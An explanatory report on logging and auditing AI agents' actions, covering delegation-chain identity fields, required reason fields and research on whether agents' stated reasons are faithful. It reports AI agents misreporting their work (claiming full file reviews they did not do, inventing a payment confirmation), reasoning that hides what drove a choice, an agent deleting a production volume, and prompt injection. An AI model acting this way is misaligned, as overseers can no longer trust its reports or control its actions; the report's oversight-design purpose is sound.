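If the agent had a separate role, CloudTrail would show that role whether the agent used an MCP server or the command line. AWS recommends such roles, with narrower permissions than the equivalent human ones, and suggests tagging them so that a company can list them all. When a coding assistant runs on an engineer's own machine, however, the engineer has to select the role. If her ordinary credentials are also stored there, the agent may be able to use those instead.

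In June, AWS (2026) announced that an agent using the AWS MCP Server can specify a different profile with each command, which makes it easier to switch between accounts and roles in one conversation. An agent that confuses the test system with production can still specify the wrong profile, although AWS claims that there is "no risk of commands reaching the wrong account" because each request specifies its profile. With this feature, one repair may also appear under several identities in the logs of several accounts, so it becomes more important that all the entries share a session ID.

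### What Google Cloud and GitHub record

Google Cloud's *AuditLog* describes a log format that can record more of a delegation chain. One field lists the identities that gained access to a service account through direct token exchanges, in their original order. Google calls this impersonation, but unlike in Jones's version, the log still identifies the agent or person behind the account. If the engineer's identity had gained access to "ops-automation" this way, the entry could show both identities.

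Google has a separate field for cases where "service A uses its own account to do something for user B". It records the user who started the request and the jobs involved along the way. Other fields hold the ID of the OAuth application acting for the user and a reason for the request. Google also records the caller's description of its own software, but warns that this description is unauthenticated.

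The format also has a `callerAgent` object for "information set when the caller is an agent". According to its documentation as of October 2026, the object's type has no fields. Google has reserved a place for the agent's identity, but a reviewer can't yet count on finding a product, model or session there.

Google sometimes redacts the email address of the person or account that made the request, for privacy reasons. Jones similarly suggests that a token might identify a user only by a pseudonym. An auditor can still identify the user if the company keeps a protected list that links pseudonyms to people, and keeps it for as long as the log.

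GitHub's audit log records the agent and the person in separate fields. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, `actor_is_agent` is true for every agent event, and `user` is the person who initiated it. A third field, `agent_session_id`, identifies the session and appears only when the event came from an agent session. If the checkout configuration were in a GitHub repository and GitHub's Copilot agent had proposed the edit, the reviewer could find the engineer and the session in a single entry.

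GitHub also links commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) to the logs of the agent sessions that produced them. A reviewer who notices the new limit in the file can therefore trace it back to the session. This helps because a commit normally stays in the repository's history for years, while the filtered view of agent activity in the audit log covers only the last 180 days. For some enterprise customers, GitHub can also stream the requests and responses that pass through Copilot. These records include a user ID, but their listed fields don't include the agent session ID, so they are harder to match to a session.

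GitHub can only label an agent it recognizes. If a different agent on the engineer's laptop sent the change to GitHub with her personal token, the audit log would presumably show the change as hers. None of the AWS, Google Cloud or GitHub identity fields described here gives the model version or the agent's configuration. The harness has to record those, along with a session ID that also appears in the target system's log.

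### When one agent hands work to another

A delegation chain can break at any handoff. If the checkout agent passes its own token to a helper, the helper's actions appear under the checkout agent's name. If the helper has its own service account but doesn't receive the session ID, its actions appear unrelated to the repair.

Nian and colleagues call their measure for this *attribution completeness*. It is the share of relevant actions that an auditor can trace through the whole delegation chain, back to the person who asked. Suppose the checkout agent used one helper to fetch the logs and another to restart the service:

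| Action | Actual chain | Chain in the record | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the logs | engineer, checkout agent, log helper | log helper | no |
| Read the file | engineer, checkout agent | engineer, checkout agent | yes |
| Edit the file | engineer, checkout agent | engineer, checkout agent | yes |
| Restart the service | engineer, checkout agent, restart helper | engineer, restart helper | no |

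Two of the four actions have a complete chain, so attribution completeness is 2/4 = 0.5. The record contains 7 of the 10 names it should, or 70%, but that figure overstates how complete the attribution is. The reviewer would think that the engineer had instructed the restart helper directly. The reviewer might then ask the engineer to explain ordering a restart at a busy moment, when the checkout agent had made that decision.

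The score counts every action equally, but a missing name matters more for the restart, which may have cut off customers, than for the log fetch. The logs helper could still matter a great deal if its summary misled the checkout agent. A complete chain can also be wrong. If the harness writes the engineer's name into every record by default, including records of a repair that a monitoring alert started automatically, the score could be 1 despite the false attribution. The shop can guard against this by taking names from tokens that the authorization server issued rather than from text that an agent supplies.

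### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Text that several agents wrote together may still exist when the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues used a technique called implicit execution tracing to estimate which agent wrote each part of such a text. While each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone who holds the keys can later look for these patterns in the text.

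The technique would help the shop only a little, although the tool attributed most of the text correctly in the researchers' tests. The team would have to set it up before the incident, and a team that planned ahead could also keep a second copy of its logs. A restart command is only a few words long, which is too little text for the pattern to work. Identifying the log helper as the writer of a misleading summary would be useful, but the wording can't show which person started the session or which credentials the agent used.

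### Why the agent that acted may not be at fault

Even a complete and accurate chain only establishes who took part. Suppose the restart helper restarted checkout while customers were paying. It was following an instruction from the checkout agent, which had relied on the log helper's summary that omitted a warning about payments in progress. The engineer had told the checkout agent to fix the errors "as fast as possible", and the maintaining team had given it a restart tool with no check for active payments. The record can identify the restart helper as the component that sent the command, but most reviewers would look for the main fault elsewhere.

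AWS describes several ways an agent can misuse its permissions, and they can produce very similar log entries. An agent might delete production data because it mistook the data for temporary files or reasoned badly about which files were in use. An outsider might have planted instructions in something the agent read, a technique known as prompt injection. Or someone might have tampered with a tool, which then used the agent's credentials to perform an operation. In that case, the log may correctly identify the credentials and the session even though the model never chose the operation.

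To find where a failure began, the reviewer needs the inputs to each step as well as the names of the agents involved. If the transcript shows that the log helper received the warning and dropped it, she should look at the helper's instructions or its model. If the warning was never in the logs, changing the helper won't prevent the next incident. Identity fields can't settle whether the engineer, the maintaining team or the vendor is accountable for the damage, because that depends partly on what the company and the law expect of each of them.

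## Requiring a reason for each action

Even if the record of the edit to the checkout configuration includes full arguments, a named engineer and an approval, the colleague who reviews it may still have to guess why the limit went up. A reason field in the action record, which states why the agent took the action, is meant to prevent this. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on how Google limits access to its systems, lists "Why?" with "Who?" and "When?" among the details of a request that an audit log should capture.

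A stated purpose lets the reviewer test whether the action made sense. If the agent states that it raised the connection limit from 20 to 50 because requests were timing out while waiting for a connection, she can check the service's logs for those timeouts and ask whether a limit of 50 would help. Without a stated purpose, the change could have been made for many reasons, including to prepare for a sale the next morning, and she can't test it against all of them.

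A reason also helps distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong step when the logged command is the same. Suppose the agent restarts checkout "to load the new connection limit". The goal is sensible, but the restart was a mistake if the service could have reloaded its configuration without cutting anyone off. The maintaining team should then give the agent a reload tool. If the agent instead restarts checkout "to reset the error count so that the alert closes", the goal is wrong, and the team needs to change the instructions about what counts as a repair.

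It also matters when the reason is recorded. Once the errors have stopped, almost any explanation of the edit sounds sensible, and if the restart had cut off customers, whoever explained it later would have a motive to describe it differently. A reason stored before the action can't be adjusted to fit the outcome, though it may still not be the reason that actually produced the action.

### Google's tickets and reason codes

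Barrett and colleagues describe a method that Google calls structured justification. When an employee's action creates an audit log entry, Google can attach a reference to the entry, such as a bug, ticket or customer case number. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case, software can check that the details belong to the customer who opened that case. This check would be much harder to automate if employees gave their reasons in free text. Barrett and colleagues call the method key to scaling Google's audits, but they give no figures on how much misuse the checks have caught.

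The same ticket reference can control access in advance. A company can block support workers from customer records by default and admit only those with an open ticket. It can later narrow that access to one customer, certain data and a limited time. The software has to look the ticket up, or an employee could type any number in the right format. Barrett and colleagues warn that this validation takes extra work to build and may change how on-call and customer service staff do their jobs.

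Google also uses fixed codes. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists twelve that can accompany a request to use a customer's encryption keys, including codes for a customer support case, a legal request and a production alert. Customers can set policies that allow or deny a request based on its code. Two of the codes also indicate recent unusual activity, such as a Google administrator resetting the organisation's root account within the past seven days. The software that generates the code can include this information even if the caller doesn't think to mention it or prefers not to.

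Other codes are for missing reasons. One means that Google expects no reason, because a service involved doesn't fully support the feature. Another means that the feature is on but no reason is available, perhaps because of a bug. If the field is absent, the customer hasn't turned the feature on. The shop could copy this system, since a blank reason is as ambiguous as a blank approval field. But Google warns that some log displays show the "unspecified" code as an empty string.

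Codes can be too coarse to tell one repair from another. On a night with several incidents, "production alert" might cover every command that anyone runs, and the reviewer would need an incident number as well. For ordinary requests to Google's services, Google Cloud's *System parameters* documents a header (extra information sent along with a request) called `X-Goog-Request-Reason`, which lets the caller give a reason for the audit log. Google's example is a support ticket number. Google Cloud's log format includes a matching `reason` field among the request attributes. The documentation doesn't describe any check that the ticket exists.

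A plain text search of these logs can miss a reason, because Google keeps a reason in plain text only if it consists of letters, digits and spaces. It encodes anything else in base64, which represents data with a limited set of characters. The incident number INC-4821 contains a hyphen, so it would appear as `SU5DLTQ4MjE=`, and a search for the number would find nothing. The shop could avoid this by writing "INC 4821".

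### Reasons for changing data in drug manufacturing

Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines covers computerised systems. Under its 2011 text, quoted in *Audit Trail Review required before Each Batch Release?*, a company should document the reason whenever someone changes or deletes data relevant to good manufacturing practice. *Audit Trail Review by the QP / Dealing with a Lack of Justification* treats a missing reason as a deficiency if the system can record one. If the system can't, the company needs a workaround, such as a written procedure for documenting changes.

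The draft revision of *Annex 11*, which the international Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is preparing jointly with EU inspectors, goes further. Under the heading "Who, what, when, why", it calls for systems that automatically prompt users for a reason when they replace an old value with a new one. The system should record this at the time, not at the end of the process. Anyone who acknowledges a critical alarm should add a comment explaining why. The draft accepts that reviewing every entry may not be effective, but it calls verifying the reason for a change "a key element" of the review.

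The European Medicines Agency's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the European Commission a final text, so the wording may still change. The revision concerns medicines for people. Veterinary medicines have had separate, binding manufacturing rules since July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

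The draft asks for an audit trail of "manual user interactions", which doesn't include an agent's tool calls. It would also prompt for a reason only when a value is replaced, which is too narrow for the checkout repair. The edit would bring up the prompt because it replaces 20 with 50, but the restart would not. The shop needs a reason for both, because the restart is the step that can cut off customers in mid-payment.

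### Adding a reason to the tool call

A system can prompt a person with a box on the screen. For an agent, the equivalent is an extra argument in the tool call. Preloop's *Per-Tool Justification* documents this for a product that checks agents' tool calls and can hold them for approval. If the shop used it for its restart tool, the process would be:

1. An administrator marks the tool `justification: required` in a policy file or in the web interface.
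2. Preloop adds a text parameter called `justification` to the tool's schema, the description of the tool and its arguments that the model receives.
3. The model writes a call that contains the name of the service and a reason.
4. Preloop's server rejects the call with an error message if the reason is missing or empty.
5. If there is a reason, the server removes it from the arguments and stores it separately as `agent_reasoning`. The restart tool therefore receives only the arguments it knows how to handle.
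6. If the restart also needs approval, the approver sees the reason and the arguments together in an email, a Slack message or a phone notification.
7. The audit log keeps the reason alongside the tool's name, the remaining arguments, the policy decision and the time.

After step 2, the schema might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "restart_service",
  "parameters": {
    "properties": {
      "service": {"type": "string"},
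      "justification": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Why this restart is needed now."
      }
    },
    "required": ["service", "justification"]
  }
}
```

Preloop's example is close to the checkout case. An agent asks to restart a service that has been returning errors since a configuration change, and explains that the restart will load the corrected configuration. The sample notification to the approver mentions the errors but not the corrected configuration. An approver who saw only the notification wouldn't know what the restart was supposed to achieve, or that she should check whether anyone had corrected the file. Preloop may have shortened the example, but the shop should make sure that its approvers see the whole explanation.

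Pingili (2026), in *Logging What AI Agents Do in Salesforce*, builds the same mechanism without a separate product. The agent closes customer support cases in Salesforce, a customer management system, and its tool has a required `reasoning` argument. Pingili recommends a strict mode that makes the model fill in every required argument, and also recommends having the program reject any call that lacks a reason and ask the model to try again.

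Pingili's log also keeps a snapshot of the information the agent had, such as the last few messages on the case, which lets a reviewer check the agent's reason. If the agent closed a case because the customer wrote that the problem was solved, the reviewer can look for that message. An optional confidence score from the model lets compliance staff pull up every closure that scored below 0.7, but Pingili offers no evidence that low-scoring closures are more likely to be wrong.

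The software should record the reason in the entry it writes before the action, but Pingili's program writes its only log row, including the reason, after updating the case.

Both sample schemas also list the reason after the other arguments. A model produces its output in order, so if it follows the schema, it writes the command before the reason. The shop can easily put the reason first, although that doesn't guarantee the reason will be truthful.

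### Two kinds of justification in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the word "justification" for two things. One is an explanation written by the model. When the model asks for approval to run a command with more permissions than its sandbox (a restricted environment) allows, its instructions tell it to give a one-sentence explanation in a `justification` parameter. These instructions appear in a copy of a code change called *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*.

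The people who configure Codex write the other explanation. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows rules that allow certain commands without approval, each with a justification. One rule lets Codex view pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub because this access is read-only. Someone writes that justification once, for the command in general, so it can't explain why the agent ran the command at 02:13 on a particular night. If the shop's log put both explanations in one column, a reviewer could easily mistake the company's standing justification for the agent's reason.

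### What to ask for, and how often

Preloop suggests an optional reason field for companies that want explanations in the log without blocking the agent, and recommends a required field for high-risk tools such as shell commands, deletions and deployments. An optional field never delays the work, but the calls without a reason may be the ones that most need explaining. A required field adds little work, because a rejected call usually requires one more response from the model.

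For an important action, the shop should ask for both a structured reason and a free-text explanation. The structured reason, INC-4821, shows why anyone was working on checkout that night, and software can check it. It doesn't explain why the agent chose 50 rather than 30, or why it raised the limit instead of looking for whatever was holding the connections open. A sentence of free text can explain these decisions, but software can't easily check the explanation.

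Another option is to ask the agent for one reason for the whole task, which the harness would store once and attach to every action record in the session. This stops working when the agent does something the reason doesn't cover. At PocketOS, the agent deleted a storage volume in the middle of a routine task, and the record of the deletion would have carried the routine task's reason. A separate reason for that command might have mentioned the credential problem and the agent's guess that the deletion would affect only the test system. If the agent had to wait for a person to read that reason, the person could have stopped the deletion.

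Requiring a reason for every action creates the opposite problem, because many of the reasons will be nearly identical. In the longer version of the checkout repair, the agent makes 43 calls. The first 40 are diagnostic, and their reasons would all be some variation on "looking for the cause". The shop can instead attach the incident number to the whole session and require a written reason only for the three calls that try to change something: the refused edit, the successful edit and the restart.

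### Three reasons for the same edit

Here are three reasons that the agent might give for raising the connection limit from 20 to 50:

| Kind | Reason | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | "Updating the configuration to fix the issue." | Nothing. The arguments already show an update to the configuration. |
| Plausible but uncheckable | "Checkout needs more database connections to handle the load reliably." | Learn what the agent was aiming for, then investigate from scratch. |
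| Checkable | "INC-4821. From 01:50 to 02:10, 212 of 240 checkout errors were timeouts waiting for a connection. The database accepts 200 connections and other services use up to 110, so 50 will fit. These timeouts should stop within five minutes of the restart." | Look up the incident, count the errors, redo the sum and compare the prediction with the logs. |

The uncheckable reason is better than the useless one because it shows that the agent was trying to add capacity. But it contains no figure, time or source. Even if the reviewer found that traffic had been normal that night, she couldn't say the reason was wrong, because "reliably" could mean almost anything.

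With the checkable reason, she can start by checking the incident and the error count. Suppose both are correct. She then redoes the sum, 110 + 50 = 160, which is under 200. But she knows that checkout runs as three identical copies and that the limit applies to each, so together they can open 150 connections, bringing the total to 260. Under the old limit of 20, the total was at most 170. The highest limit that fits is 30, which gives a total of exactly 200.

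The timeouts stopped, as the agent predicted, but this was at two in the morning, when few people were shopping. During the day, the database might run out of connections and start refusing them to checkout and other services. The agent had a sensible goal but chose the wrong number, and the reviewer could find the mistake because its stated reason included the calculation. She could also see that the agent counted timeouts but didn't explain what was holding the connections open, which gave her a good idea of where to look next.

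### Whether required reasons turn into filler

The main objection to requiring reasons is that people write anything to get past the required field. *How should we control access to user data?*, a strategy for a company preparing to go public, describes an example. The company found a clear and reasonable purpose, such as a support ticket, whenever staff had opened customer data. But the written reasons were consistently poor because busy people had to copy information by hand many times a day. Reviewers had little to work with, and it was unclear whether most of the audits made customer data any safer.

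The strategy reduces how often staff have to type a reason. If a support worker is assigned a customer's open ticket, the software grants access and records the ticket as the reason, then withdraws access when someone closes or reassigns the ticket. Staff can still type a reason by hand, but the security team sees every typed reason, and the company notifies an employee's manager if they do this repeatedly. The strategy is a plan and includes no results, though it is consistent with Google's experience with structured references.

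An agent can write a full sentence as easily as a single word, which may make filler harder to detect. A reviewer recognises it at once when a bored employee writes "fix" or "see ticket", but a model can produce a fluent, specific-sounding sentence for every file it reads, and a check for empty fields won't catch the ones that are filler.

The shop can reduce filler by requiring reasons only for consequential actions. Codex's instructions do roughly this, since they call for a one-sentence reason when a command needs extra permissions. A tool's developer can also label it as destructive, and OpenAI has Codex ask for approval before every call to a tool with that label. This works only if the developer applied the label correctly. A rule that covers only changes would also miss some important actions, such as reading payment details, which is Google's example.

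For consequential actions, the shop can demand an incident number and have its gateway check the number before it forwards the call:

- Does the incident exist, and is it still open? This catches invented and outdated numbers.
- Does it concern the checkout service? This catches a real number from unrelated work.
- Does it belong to the engineer at the start of the delegation chain? This catches a number from someone else's incident.
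- Did a person or the monitoring system open it? This catches an incident that the agent opened to justify its own action.

The harness could also fill in the incident number from the session, so that the model can't invent one. Every command would then carry the number, even commands unrelated to the incident, so the organization would depend heavily on the check that the incident concerns the right system.

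Passing these checks shows only that the action belongs to a real incident. A limit of 5,000 would pass all four. Someone still has to read the written reasons, or a sample of them, and searching for near-identical wording across unrelated actions is an easy way to find likely filler.

Written reasons can also contain personal data. Pingili's sample reason quotes a customer's message, and Preloop stores reasons and also sends them by email and Slack. Any filter that removes personal data from the arguments has to cover the reason field too.

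Finally, the ticket system may be down at two in the morning, perhaps because of the same fault the agent is trying to repair. If the gateway refuses every call without a valid ticket number, it will block the repair. The shop could instead let the engineer approve the action under an explicit code, such as "ticket system unavailable", and have someone review it afterwards. The colleague can search for that code the next day.

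## How far a stated reason can be trusted

Suppose the agent raises checkout's connection limit and gives the reason "the service is returning errors". The colleague reviewing the edit can check whether the service was returning errors at the time. She may also want to know whether the errors led the model to make the edit. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it describes what actually drove the choice. The reviewer will also care whether the reason helps her judge the edit.

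A reason can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the errors were real but the model chose to raise the limit because of an old recommendation in a configuration file comment, the reason is accurate but unfaithful. The reason is faithful but false if the agent read an outdated log and acted on errors that had already stopped. Either reason could still be useful if it leads the colleague to check the error log.

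### What doctors write when they override an alert

Hospitals have long required staff to give reasons for certain decisions, and researchers have compared some of these reasons with patients' records. For example, when a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with another, the prescribing software shows an alert. A doctor who overrides it usually has to pick a reason from a list or type one.

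*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The most common reason, given in 44% of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". Doctors chose "other", which calls for a typed explanation, 98 times and left the explanation blank 80 of those times.

A pharmacist then searched the records of patients for whom the override had been medically acceptable. In 121 of these cases the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but only 43 patients (35.5%) had the right test ordered in time. Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. Statements about the past were more often consistent with the records. When doctors wrote that the patient had already tolerated the combination, enough time had passed for this to be plausible in 63 of 78 cases.

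These rates may be worse than average, because the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. A doctor who broke a promise may also have meant it and then forgotten, rather than lied. The same goes for an agent that writes "I will check the error rate after the restart", so a reviewer should look for evidence of the check.

Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80 explanations that doctors left blank. Most of these doctors probably had a reason, and it was in a record they kept for another purpose.

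Reasons were much worse at two hospitals in Riyadh. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million overrides:

- For 37.7%, the doctor selected no reason.
- For another 43.4%, the reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert.
- Doctors typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

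Yet two pharmacists assessed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate, so a worthless reason was poor evidence of a bad decision. Most of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several just by combining tablets of different strengths into one dose. Doctors had to explain their overrides so often, and usually over such minor issues, that they stopped trying to give useful reasons.

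Even a reason written as a full sentence may not show whether a decision was appropriate. In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) collected 560 typed justifications from 50 clinicians, who knew that their colleagues could read them. The justifications averaged 29 characters. Three physicians tried to judge from the text alone whether each decision was appropriate, and rated 65% as uncertain.

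One justification the physicians did rate as appropriate was "have exhausted alternatives", for an opioid prescription. A clinician who had tried nothing else could have typed the same words and received the same rating. The physicians were judging whether the reason would be good if true, and a reviewer who reads only the reason field can't judge more than that.

Requiring a reason may still improve behaviour. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that visible justifications reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to a comparison group. A smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, had found no significant effect. Brown and colleagues suggest that the requirement makes clinicians slow down and worry about their reputation.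 A model has no professional reputation to protect, so the benefit may not carry over to agents.

### Emergency access to patient records

Many hospitals also have break-glass access, which lets staff open a patient's record in an emergency without the normal approval. Someone should then review each use. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them so often that they were no longer exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons in it were preset or uninformative. The few informative reasons helped show which kinds of normal access staff lacked.

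Exceptions can become routine on a large scale. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites research from Norway in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

In Australia, patients can restrict access to their national health record, but clinicians can override this in an emergency. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* quotes the Australian National Audit Office, which found that monthly uses of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Clinicians used it as intended in only 8.2% of instances.

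Confusion, rather than an invented emergency, is a plausible explanation for at least part of the other 91.8%. Some users may have pressed the emergency button for a record that had no restrictions to override. *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, by the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, found a lack of oversight, governance and awareness.

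### How researchers test a model's stated reasoning

A doctor's promise to order a test leaves something to look for in the patient's record. Whether a reason is faithful is harder to establish, because it concerns what happened inside the model. Researchers usually test this by planting a cue:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that favours a different answer.
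3. They select the cases where the answer changed to match the hint. Since the hint was the only difference, it probably caused most of these changes.
4. They read the reasoning that the model wrote before it answered, and count how often it mentions the hint.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's well-known *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), models mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used one. This figure is rough because the rate varied with the model and the kind of hint.

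In that test design, the hint is usually in the user's message, but an agent gets most of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the same cue in either the user's message or a tool's output. The cues revealed a preference, such as the user's political leaning, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to fit the answer to that preference.

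They use three rates. To illustrate, suppose the old comment in the checkout configuration recommends a limit of 50 and the shop runs the repair 100 times on a test copy. The agent chooses 50 in 60 of the runs, and in 15 of those 60 its reasoning records a decision to follow the comment.

- The *cue-following rate* is 60/100 = 0.6.
- The *verbalized commitment rate* is the share of cue-following runs that record the decision, or 15/60 = 0.25.
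- The *unverbalized adoption rate* is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45. In 45 of the 100 runs, the agent did what the comment recommended and its reasoning didn't record why.

Some of those 45 runs might have ended at 50 without the comment. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue.

All 15 open-weight models tested had a lower verbalized commitment rate when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them, but warning them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. Automated monitors can also miss influences that a model's reasoning leaves out.

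Unlike the checkout repair, the experiment used questions about matters of opinion, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and the researchers wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves. Another model judged the reasoning, and a second judge confirmed the main findings but gave different absolute rates. Any single number is therefore less reliable than the direction of the result, which is not encouraging for a shop whose agent reads logs and configuration files all night.

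Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds it by changing details of ordinary prompts to see what affects a model's behaviour. In some cases the reasoning contains no false explanation but leaves out an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted the action from it.

Other results are more favourable to stated reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave agents reasoning that contradicted their own history about whether a file was locked, and their next action appeared to follow the supplied reasoning. The tests used two small Qwen models, but they suggest that what a model writes before acting can affect what it does, which is another argument for having the agent write its reason before the command.

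*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested agents in a social simulation and found that they carried out their stated decisions but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. In the checkout case, the agent might calculate that 30 is the highest safe limit, then announce 50 and set 50. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent did what it announced would miss the mistake.

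The paper also found that the measured rate of inconsistency varied by an order of magnitude with how researchers extracted the decision from the text. Searching for the last matching phrase gave a very different result from having the agent mark its decision with an explicit tag. Readers should therefore treat published rates of unfaithfulness with some caution, and a team that wants to compare decisions with actions should record each decision in its own field.

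All these experiments examine the reasoning a model writes for itself as it works. A reason field is shorter and written for someone else to read, and it may leave out even more. If the harness saves both, the colleague can check them for disagreements. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the same model wrote both.

### When an agent misreports its own work

Reasons often include claims about what the agent has done, such as "I checked the logs of all three copies of checkout". The reviewer can check these claims against the harness's record of tool calls, without knowing what went on inside the model.

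*MCAIR* (2026) defines one kind of misreport by an agent. The agent's final report is unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task, but the recorded steps do not support that conclusion. Each condition is a yes-or-no judgment. The paper treats this as a mismatch, not as proof that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

Such mismatches are common in at least one kind of work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files, including a billing service's code and a collection of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

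In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap. Nothing in the prompts encouraged this, and the files were small enough for each model to read in full. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Models differ in how they misreport incomplete reviews. When its review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage 59% of the time but never left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made the false claim only 9.8% of the time but left the gap unmentioned 65.9% of the time. A team that checked only for false statements would think Grok-4.6 was fairly reliable. To find omissions, the team also needs to compare the files the agent should have read with those it opened.

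A short repair may produce fewer misreports than a long review. But Smyth and colleagues also cite a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions outside the laboratory, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misaligned behaviour that researchers identified. Delegation adds another risk, because an agent may repeat a subagent's claims. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on such claims "without verifying them". If the log helper claims to have read every log, the checkout agent may repeat that claim in its stated reason.

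A false claim can also lead to real actions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking a tour clicked the "Pay" button and reported seeing a payment confirmation that was not in the tool's output. It then created calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. An audit trail would record each event as a successful action, but the stated reason for it would rest on a payment that nobody could confirm.

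### False comfort, or a claim to check

One could argue that reason fields do more harm than good. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents' reasons for using tools were plausible after-the-fact justifications that may not have determined what happened. A well-written reason could lead a tired engineer to approve an edit she would otherwise have questioned, and the next day lead the reviewer to close the case too early.

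Even a false reason is a dated claim that someone can check. Slight and colleagues could count how many promises doctors broke only because the software had made doctors record each promise. Without a recorded reason, a reviewer can't show that the agent was wrong about the service.

The checkout edit tests both arguments. The agent submitted it at 02:13 with the reason "the service is returning errors", and the service kept its own error log. The colleague might find any of the following:

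| Error log before 02:13 | What the colleague learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Errors up to the moment of the edit | The reason was accurate. | Whether the errors drove the edit, and why the agent chose 50 |
| No errors after 02:05 | The reason was false when the agent gave it. | Whether the agent read an old log or none at all, until she checks its tool calls |
| Errors that began just after an earlier restart by the same agent | The reason was accurate, but the agent may have caused the errors itself. | Whether the service needed any repair before that restart |

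The reason field is useful when the errors had already stopped, because the colleague can disprove the reason in a few minutes and then use the harness's record to work out what to fix. If the agent read an old log, the maintaining team can make it fetch a new one before every edit. If it read no log, it made up the errors, which is a more serious problem.

The sceptic has the better case when the errors are real. "The service is returning errors" is true throughout an incident, and would be just as true if the agent had deleted the database. The colleague learns almost nothing by confirming it about whether a limit of 50 was sensible. If she treats a confirmed reason as a justified action, she will be wrongly reassured. The error log also can't show that the old comment influenced the choice.

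Requiring an agent to give a reason is useful if the reason is specific enough to be proved false and someone checks it. The risk of trusting a false reason is greatest when a person has to approve the action in advance, because she has only a minute or two and cannot yet see the outcome. The approval screen should show her the current error count from the monitoring system next to the agent's reason.

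### Testimony and evidence

A stated reason is testimony, so its value depends on what the agent had seen and how accurately the model reports it. An error count that the monitoring system sends straight to the audit trail is independent evidence, because it never passes through the model. The shop should store both the stated reason and independent evidence for any action that matters.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a simple statement from an agent can contain several claims, each of which can fail separately. Suppose the agent writes that 212 of 240 errors were timeouts. The colleague would need to check that:

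- the agent actually fetched the log, which the harness's record of tool calls shows
- the log it received contained 240 errors, which the saved output shows
- 212 of them were timeouts, which she can count
- the output covered all three copies of checkout, which she can check against the service's own logs

The agent shouldn't choose the evidence for its stated reason, because it may misquote log lines or leave out the ones that point to another cause. Instead, the gateway can query the monitoring system when the edit request arrives and attach the error count for the previous ten minutes. Two agents' accounts also aren't independent if one is based on the other. If the checkout agent's reason repeats the log helper's summary, the colleague still has only one source, the log helper.

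Denmark applies a similar idea to patient records. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, software checks hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners (GPs) and referrals to specialists for signs that a doctor was treating the patient. If a GP or specialist with no such connection opens a record, the patient receives a letter. The check doesn't depend on any reason the doctor gives. The shop could similarly flag any restart that cites errors when the monitoring system recorded none.

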